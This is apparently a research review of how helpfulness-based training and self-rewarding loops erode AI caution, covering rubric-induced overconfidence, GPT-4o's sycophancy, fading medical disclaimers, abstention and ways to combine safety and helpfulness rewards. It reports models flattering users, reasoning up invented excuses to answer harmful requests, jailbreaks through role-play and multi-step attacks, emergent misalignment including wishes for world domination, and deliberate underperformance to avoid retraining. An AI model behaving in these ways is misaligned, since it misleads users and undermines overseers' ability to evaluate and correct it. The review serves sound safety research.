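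- **Objective and grounded interaction.** The answer should stick to the substance of the request, without flattery and without commentary on the question or the conversation.

The two prescriptive rubrics forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and forbid explaining why the answer is a good one.

These rules are reasonable, and two of them discourage flattery, but none mentions harm or rewards admitting doubt. Several could penalize a sentence such as "this may not apply in your country", because it adds detail, makes a single choice less clear and can look like commentary.

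Moonshot's developers warn that the rubrics may favour answers that "appear confident and assertive", even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the developers say that rewarding decisive answers may also discourage cautious ones. As a result, they write, the model "may occasionally overstate certainty".

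The published prescriptive rules don't mention disclaimers or hedging. They ban explaining why an answer is good, but that doesn't obviously cover admitting that it may be wrong. Either the published version is incomplete or the judge applied the ban more broadly than its wording suggests. Someone who read only the rules could easily have missed the effect on hedging.

Other parts of the training may have limited that effect. A separate judge looked for factual claims that the material given to the model didn't support, and its verdicts also served as a reward. This discourages some overconfidence, but not when the model answers from memory. The model could also weigh the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so a learned habit of caution might have survived. But the training penalty measured distance from the previous version of the model, which does little to prevent a slow drift from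 the original.

Kimi K2's developers rewarded refusals separately. They wrote requests involving risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and one model turned these into jailbreaks by adding, for example, role-play or an academic setting. A judge marked each attempt as a success or a failure against a rubric for that task. In the developers' own safety tests, Kimi K2 passed 100% of tests using plain criminal requests, but only 56% to 58% under two methods that refine an attack over several steps. *Kimi K2* describes no comparable reward for expressing doubt on ordinary questions. A model trained this way could keep refusing dangerous requests while its everyday answers became overconfident.

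The developers don't report how often the model hedged before and after this training, so their warning is an informed judgement. Independent tests of later Kimi models can't confirm it either, because they measure the combined result of pretraining, supervised examples and several rewards. To isolate the rubrics' effect, researchers would need to compare the model with a second copy trained without them.

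### The flattering GPT-4o

A reward can also weaken caution by diluting another reward that protects it. OpenAI described such a case after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in spring 2025. The diluting reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not from the model judging its own answers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A more careful model might have questioned a rash plan or suggested waiting.

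The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the feedback reward.

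Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 0.5 lower on user feedback. With weights of 80% for the primary signal and 20% for user feedback, the candid answer scores 0.14 higher overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, even though neither answer's score on either signal has changed. These figures are invented, as OpenAI has not disclosed its weights.

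OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Developers who check a self-training loop only by its helpfulness scores would miss the same kind of problem, because those scores would also be what rewarded the behaviour.

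### Counting medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how often the answers included an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

| Release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
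|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

On medical images, the rate fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for those from 2025.

The trend is less regular than it looks in the table. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, so most other models from that year must already have been close to zero. Sharma and colleagues estimate a fall of 8.1 points a year, but they do so by fitting a straight line to the four yearly averages.

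Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor, which makes a large difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' test, yet 89% of its answers here included advice to see a doctor, in some cases urgently. The two studies also used different questions, which may explain part of the contrast. GPT-4o rated the answers, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample of them was moderate to substantial.

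Even studies that look for explicit disclaimers can get very different results. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* defined disclaimers similarly to Sharma and colleagues, and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. On Sharma and colleagues' chest X-rays, OpenAI's models from late 2024 gave them as rarely as 1% to 2% of the time. Newer models still give disclaimers in some cases. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in all of its answers to written questions but none of its answers about images.

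It is therefore unclear how much medical caution has declined in general. Models may have dropped "I am not a doctor" but kept "you should see a doctor". A helpfulness judge might well score the two differently, because the second gives the user something to do.

The cause of the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured is also unknown. They say they can't link it to particular design changes because companies don't publish how their models' safety features work. Training on helpfulness scores could have contributed, as could different example answers, a deliberate decision to drop stock phrases, or greater accuracy. On images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1.

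### Admitting ignorance

Researchers know more about how training affects a model's willingness to say that it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state its weight. A model passes if it abstains, which means expressing doubt, pointing out the problem or asking for the missing fact instead of giving a definite answer. This is caution, not safety refusal. A small Llama model judged the answers and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

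Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training, so their results can be compared directly with the safety scores Lambert and colleagues published. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during supervised training and again during preference training. It then fell during the final stage, which rewarded correct mathematics and following instructions in ways a program could check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply during supervised training.

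Refusals and admissions of ignorance don't necessarily rise and fall together. Tülu 3's safety scores fell most clearly during preference training, while abstention was mostly improving. They changed little in the final stage, when abstention got worse.

The rubric may help explain this. UltraFeedback's criteria, which guided the preference stage, reward honesty about uncertainty but do not reward avoiding harm. We would expect this pattern if models keep the forms of caution that the rubric rewards. However, the training data also included requests that a model should not simply answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues did not test a version without the honesty criterion.

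Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they started from, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models had learned from worked examples, so the result doesn't show the direct effect of a reward.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have some internal signal that a problem can't be solved but fail to tell the user. At least part of the damage seems to be in what the models report, and it is partly reversible. When Kirichenko and colleagues added an instruction describing when a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often.

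### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for confident errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever there is any chance of being right.

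Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One says when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. The second scores higher on tests that give no credit for admitting doubt, although it gives users more false information. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to prefer the one that guesses. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

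Taking points off for errors changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below show their calculated scores with and without a one-point penalty for each error.

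| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model, even though three quarters of its answers were wrong. The newer model admitted ignorance more often, so later training does not always remove admissions of doubt.

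The same arithmetic applies when a right-or-wrong score is the training reward, as in Tülu 3's final stage, where an admission of ignorance earned no more than a mistake. It applies less directly to a written helpfulness rubric. A judge without access to the correct answer may give full marks to a confident error, which rewards guessing even more than a test does. But a judge that rewards honesty may score the admission higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers and that using language models as judges makes the problem worse. The paper draws this explanation from earlier work, not from new measurements.

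Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few separate tests for false claims would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

### A rubric that asks for caution

A self-training loop can also reward caution. Ye and colleagues built a medical loop in which Qwen3-32B graded its own answers and those grades served as the reward. The loop used HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote, many of them for a single conversation. An answer gains points for each good feature and loses points for each listed fault. The total is divided by the most points an answer could gain, and results below zero count as zero.

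In one example, the rubric penalised unjustified certainty and rewarded a specific, useful form of caution. A user writing in French asks whether a tetanus booster is due every five years or every ten. The rubric gives 8 points for establishing where the user lives, because recommendations vary. It deducts 6 points for stating a rule about boosters after an injury without naming the country it applies to, and 8 for recommending a booster every three to five years. The original model stated the rule without naming a country and didn't ask where the user was, so it scored zero. The trained model addressed location and earned full marks.

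The improved answer was also extremely long, with 15 numbered sections that repeated much of the same advice. Across the test, Ye and colleagues found large gains in completeness and in attention to the user's situation, but the answers became less concise and harder to read. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, so some of the added caution may have come with the added length, and a warning in the twelfth section may not help the user much.

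Ye and colleagues report that, on the theme of responding under uncertainty, the model's verdicts on other answers agreed with physicians' verdicts more often after training. They did not count hedges or test whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The experiment supports the idea that a model can learn from its own grading when the criteria ask for caution, but it doesn't establish that the model became better at expressing doubt.

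### When fewer hedges are an improvement

A hedge about accuracy is useful if it helps the reader tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, hedges 40 of its answers and gets 10 wrong. If 4 of the wrong answers are hedged, the error rate is 10% with or without a hedge, and removing the hedges would only make the answers shorter. If 9 of the wrong answers are hedged, hedged answers are wrong 22.5% of the time and the rest less than 2% of the time. Removing the hedges would then remove the warning from 9 of the 10 wrong answers.

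Some medical disclaimers seem to appear regardless of risk, which makes them useless to a patient judging when to be careful. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested both models on ten fictional patients with eye problems. It found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter.

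Warnings about consequences need a different test, because an accurate answer can still leave out a danger. The test is whether the warning gets stronger as the stakes rise. All four models in Reis and colleagues' study passed, giving more urgent advice to see a doctor when the symptoms were more serious. If a loop removed this advice along with the stock disclaimers, patients would lose guidance they could act on.

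The overall number of hedges in a self-training loop is as ambiguous as the overall number of refusals. After every round, researchers would need to count hedges separately on questions the model gets right and wrong, and warnings separately on low-risk and high-risk requests. If the drop were confined to correct, low-risk answers, the model would become more pleasant to use without becoming less safe.

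## Does the model stop recognising harm, or only stop refusing?

A model that answers a dangerous request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these cases, which need different fixes. A few training examples of refusals might be enough if the model has only stopped refusing. But if training has changed how the model judges harm, or what kind of assistant it acts as, its other behaviour will have changed too, and those examples may only hide the problem.

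The evidence comes from training on harmless examples, on wrong answers, or directly on complying with harmful requests, not from self-training that rewards only helpfulness.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama and Qwen chat models as they read requests. At the last word of a request, the activity mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. A few formatting symbols later, just before the response began, the activity mostly reflected whether the model would refuse.

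The researchers then strengthened one of these signals at a time and asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal made models refuse harmless requests but generally left the answer at no. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model. The two signals there had a similarity of 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

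Zhao, Huang and colleagues also looked at models that accepted harmful requests after further training, and found that the harm signal had barely changed. This is the most direct evidence that a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm, though the model may not act on a signal that researchers can read.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found something similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary, harmless requests and answers. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with extra safety training, the rate rose from 0% to 59.6%. The researchers also measured how strongly each layer of that version favoured particular words. Refusal words still became stronger through the network, but compliance words ended up stronger than them.

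Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the damage lies mainly in the final layers. But the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage began. Because they tracked words of refusal, their results are stronger evidence that the model keeps a tendency to refuse than that it still recognises harm.

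The same 100 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score hardly changed and unsafe answers stayed at 2.4%. Unsafe answers rose to 44.8% after 5,000 examples, so LoRA delayed the increase but did not prevent it.

### Models that reason their way to yes

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can also check there whether the models noticed the harm. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach tested reasoning models trained on harmless maths, science or code. Before this training, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while most of the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

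In about 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, the reasoning included an excuse the user had not given. For example, when the request was about stealing customers' credit card details, one model's reasoning included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. In more than 85% of such cases, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal.

When the researchers asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This is weaker evidence that they still recognise harm than it sounds, because every request in the set was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

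The models' internal sense of harm also changed. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach compared a sentence containing an excuse with an excuse-free replacement that the model wrote at the same point. The excuse lowered an internal signal of perceived harm by 2.9 points and raised a signal of compliance by 3.1. The replacement changed neither signal by more than 0.2. Strengthening the harm signal after the excuse made the model refuse more often. These models seem to have recognised the harm at first, then lowered their assessment of it by writing excuses.

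Rewarding harmful answers can produce the same sort of reasoning in a model that has explicit rules against them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short written constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used a helpfulness judge to reward thorough answers to harmful requests written in one particular disguise, and penalised the model for complying with the same requests when they were undisguised.

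This experiment comes closer than the others to having a helpfulness judge score harmful requests, though the researchers call the set-up "very contrived". After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%. Models trained on the constitution reached 60%, but had almost caught up with the original by 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still rose to 65%.

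The constitution had more effect on the reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on it produced arguments that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Reminding the models of their constitution left refusals far below their earlier level. The models apparently retained the rules but had learned to interpret them narrowly.

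### Models trained to comply with everything

Helpful-only models show what happens when developers aim for full compliance. In 2026, researchers in two AI safety research programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested five of them. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two were based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and the Opus 4.5 version sometimes did. The Sonnet 4.5 version and Jinx, one of the Qwen models, often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not learned to be helpful-only very deeply, which would mean that much of their earlier character remained.

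Some of the other faults are harder to explain as a lost habit of refusing. Four of the five models endorsed users' delusions. Most kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. Three showed some broader misalignment. Jinx was the worst, with responses that suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The Sonnet 4 version gave misaligned responses much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could serve users better.

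The researchers didn't know how most of these models had been trained, so they trained three of their own directly on complying with harmful requests, along with some maths. These models also expressed regret, flattered users and showed some misalignment, which generally grew during training. As a control, the researchers replaced the harmful data with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so further training alone did not cause these changes.

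This control seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that their models lost most of their refusals after training on 100 harmless examples. But the models and training settings differed, and the LoRA result shows how much settings matter. The control also covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't rule out damage from reinforcement learning on harmless tasks.

Training a model to comply with harmful requests is a much stronger intervention than applying a helpfulness-only rubric to ordinary requests. Every harmful example teaches the model to comply, while an ordinary self-training loop may do little to discourage refusals directly. The faults of helpful-only models are therefore a warning about the extreme case, but a poor guide to the effects of a few rounds of ordinary self-training.

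Even in the extreme case, many of the faults were avoidable. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on it as well as on compliance. These models still answered harmful requests, as intended, but showed less misalignment and regret and were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to. However, they still often endorsed delusions, and some versions deliberately underperformed on arithmetic tests more often when told that a good score would lead to retraining.

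The same study also found that some pretrained models often refused harmful requests after learning to follow instructions from maths conversations alone, so the tendency to refuse can come partly from pretraining. In helpful-only models, internal signals associated with guilt and desperation were stronger when the models answered harmful requests than when they answered harmless ones, though usually weaker than signals of calm. The models still distinguished the two kinds of request, but the researchers found little sign of hidden distress.

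### Broad misalignment without lost refusals

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a model's refusals and its character can deteriorate separately. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated topics, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

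Betley and colleagues report that the insecure-code models were broadly misaligned but typically still refused openly harmful requests. Other models, which had learned to comply with such requests, did not show the same broad misalignment. A refusal test would have detected the learned compliance but missed the broad misalignment.

Training a model to comply can affect its character to different degrees. The helpful-only study found some misalignment after this training, but the amount varied with which model had written the example answers, even when the requests were identical.

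A model without safety training may still be more vulnerable to later damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) compared safety-trained models with helpful-only versions. The helpful-only GPT-4o started with a misalignment score of 7% because it answered badly in a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users. After supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice, both versions became broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

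Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, one of them helpful-only, for insecure code or for wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. Both became misaligned, but the helpful-only version became substantially more so. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model in a self-training loop also learns from its own answers, so if the loop first weakened its refusals, later mistakes in the reward might do more harm.

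However, this reward was for wrong answers, whereas a helpfulness rubric rewards them only when the judge misses an error. Helpfulness may even protect a model, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that internal features linked to being a helpful assistant suppress this kind of misalignment.

Changing a model's persona can also stop refusals without removing whatever produces them. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards a compliant persona, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. Removing that shift slightly later in the network brought refusals back to 86%, while removing a random component had no effect. The model had evidently kept its ability to refuse under the compliant persona.

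With the compliant persona, 42% of answers got around the refusal and 56% were incoherent, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful help. The experiment changed the model's internal activity directly while it wrote each answer, so it doesn't show that training on helpfulness would create such a persona.

### Eagerness to please

Sycophancy is a plausible link between the two explanations. A judge that rewards pleasing answers could make a model more eager to please in general, which could weaken its refusals even if it recognised harm as well as before. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested part of this idea on three pretrained Qwen3.5 models.

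They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they added an internal signal of sycophancy during training, so that training would build less sycophancy into the weights, and removed the signal before testing. The largest model's rate of sycophantic answers was then 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

Reducing sycophancy did not reliably make models better at refusing harmful requests. One model's refusal rate on 296 such requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and the refusal rate also fell, by 7.1 points.

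The results changed when the researchers added a sentence or two to each harmful request, using praise, trust or disappointment to press the model to comply. The table shows changes in the refusal rate under this pressure, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary sycophancy training, compared with the original | Training with the added signal, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
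| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| 35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

Learning to please users made all three models give in more easily, and limiting what they learned restored more than half of the lost resistance in each. A self-training loop that encouraged sycophancy might therefore make a model easier to persuade, even if it still appeared to refuse direct requests normally.

The recovery figures come from selected versions of the models, and some of the training recipes were exploratory. In the tests without pressure, adding random signals sometimes improved refusals just as much, so the benefit may not always come from reducing sycophancy. Wang, Zou and Wu did not measure whether the models recognised harm. A model may know a request is harmful and still answer to please the user, but they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

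### How easily refusals come back

Refusals often return quickly, which suggests that the model has lost the habit of refusing rather than the ability to recognise harm. In models that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers down to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with an apology, with no further training, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

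Guo and colleagues argue that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because an apology contains none. But a refusal is the most natural way to continue a sentence that begins with "I'm sorry", whether or not the model recognises harm. The same doubt applies to the 10 examples, which may have taught the model to refuse anything that sounds alarming. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reading hardly changed after most of these repairs, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

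Yong and Bach also needed only 50 safety examples, mixed with 1,000 reasoning examples, to train a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. They retrained it from the original chat model, so the experiment shows more about preventing the loss than reversing it. In about 37% of the model's safe answers, the reasoning still contained an excuse for helping, but the model had become less compliant overall and refused anyway.

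Broader misalignment can fade quickly too. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But standard tests may miss misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears in particular contexts. The researchers studying helpful-only models checked their character-trained models for this by asking about power after a harmful exchange. Misalignment rose slightly in some but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models, and informal searches found no reliable trigger.

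The evidence suggests that models trained on harmless material still recognise harm but lose the habit of refusing. Training a model directly to comply with harmful requests sometimes changes more than this habit, as the endorsed delusions and ignored system prompts suggest, but how much more depends on the data and on what else the model learns. A loop that rewards only helpfulness probably falls between these cases, closer to the first if harmful requests are rare.

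Once a model has stopped refusing, however, the behaviour is not always easy to restore. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models recovered only partially. A repair made between rounds may not last either, because if the next round uses the same requests and the same judge, the scores that reduced refusals before will start to do so again.

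## Can a safety criterion inside the rubric keep refusals in place?

Developers can try to stop the scores from undoing each repair by having a judge score each answer for safety as well as helpfulness, then combining the two scores into one reward. How they combine the two largely determines which answer to a harmful request gets the highest reward.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for something dangerous and the model writes three answers. The first complies in full and scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The second refuses and scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The third is a safe completion, which gives what help is safe and withholds the rest, and it scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

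### Adding and multiplying

The simplest method is a weighted sum, where w is the share of the weight that safety carries:

reward = (1 − w) · helpfulness + w · safety

If w is the weight on safety, the refusal outscores full compliance only when 0.2(1 − w) + w is greater than 0.8(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.375. Below that weight, the rubric still ranks compliance above refusal, even though it includes a safety criterion.

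The alternative is to multiply:

reward = helpfulness · safety

| Reward | Full compliance | Refusal | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sum, 20% on safety | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Sum, 30% on safety | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Sum, 50% on safety | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If safety is one of five equally weighted criteria in a rubric, it has 20% of the weight, and full compliance still scores highest. At 30%, the safe completion scores highest, but the refusal scores lowest. A self-rewarding loop that trains on the best and worst answers would then teach the model to stop refusing. That does no harm if the model learns to write safe completions instead, but if it never writes one, the loop would train it to prefer the compliant answer.

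If the rubric multiplies helpfulness by safety, complying with a dangerous request scores 0 however helpful the answer is, and nobody has to pick a weight. But a blunt refusal with a helpfulness of 0 would also score 0, so the model would have no reason to prefer it to the dangerous answer. A slightly unsafe answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would score 0.56, outscoring the safe completion because it is more helpful.

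### Fitting the weights to the right order

Developers who sum helpfulness and safety scores don't have to guess the weights. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), adds a safety score to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. The safety score is based on a language model's estimates of the probability that each of about 20 short statements is true of an answer, for instance that it refuses, complies with part of the request, or criticises the user.

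Written rules then define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. The ideal response to a request for criminal advice might be a short apology and a refusal without a lecture. For a question about self-harm it is a sympathetic refusal, and for a harmless request on a sensitive subject it is a proper answer. Finally, the researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward put sample answers in the right order. In the invented example, the bonus for refusing would have to be larger than 0.6, the gap in helpfulness.

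They compared the resulting model with two others, one trained on helpfulness alone and one also trained on people's ratings of answers to safety-related requests. The human evaluation used requests from XSTest, and the automated one used 1,338 of OpenAI's own requests.

| Training | No disallowed content (people) | Harmless requests answered (people) | No disallowed content (automated) | Harmless requests answered (automated) |
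|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The rule-based reward produced a little over half the safety gain of the human data. It lowered scores on harmless requests by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 13 for the human data. The automated test relied on the same kind of statements as the reward, which may have inflated the rule-based model's score. But on real chat requests, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 also rated 95% of the rule-based model's answers safe, compared with 86% for the helpfulness-only model.

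The weights came from a fixed set of sample answers. If later training produced harmful answers that the helpfulness model scored much higher than any of those samples, the bonus for refusing could become too small again.

In a smaller set of models in this study, reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone made answers somewhat safer than after supervised fine-tuning, even though the data contained no safety-related requests. This result goes against the general worry about helpfulness training. Mu and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety.

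### A penalty that adjusts itself

A fixed weight can be right in the first round and too small by the third. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, avoid this by treating safety as a limit. Training maximises average helpfulness on the condition that average harm, which they call cost, stays below a threshold. In practice each answer is worth

helpfulness − λ · cost

and λ changes during training. It rises when the average cost is over the threshold and falls when the cost is under it.

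Suppose that compliance in the invented example has a cost of 1 and the other two answers have none. The safe completion then beats compliance once λ passes 0.3, and the refusal beats compliance once λ passes 0.6. At any given moment this is a weighted sum, and a λ of 0.6 puts 37.5% of the weight on safety. The advantage is that training finds the weight and keeps correcting it. If the model started to comply more often, the average cost would go up, which would raise λ.

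The weakness is that the condition only has to hold on average, so very safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, then relaxed this because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. Their cost model gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Nine answers at −1 and one at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a threshold of zero.

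Later researchers have changed this part of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a variant that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable one.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model that gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same requests. Annotators ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Human evaluators found that the final model had improved on both measures. This is useful evidence about repeated training because the model kept generating the answers it learned from. But people labelled new answers in every round, so the scores never relied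 on the model to judge harm.

### Mixing safety into the training data

The balance can also come from the data rather than a formula. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers trained a single reward model on 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer and 182,831 in which a language model had picked the less harmful one. The language model made each choice using one of 16 short principles, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

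Anthropic's earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. To fix this, the researchers first had a helpful-only model answer requests designed to provoke harmful answers, criticise its own answers using a principle, and revise them. The first revision usually removed most of the harm without becoming evasive. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions and applied reinforcement learning with the mixed reward model.

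The resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. Crowdworkers also judged it more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the test favoured the style the researchers wanted.

Training for too long produced a different fault. The model scolded users or added stock reassurance to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did capping at 60% the labelled probability that the preferred answer was better. A model can evidently exploit a safety criterion just as it can a helpfulness criterion, by repeating whatever phrases score well.

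In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared model feedback with human feedback. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Human evaluators rated 64% of answers harmless before reinforcement learning, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model.

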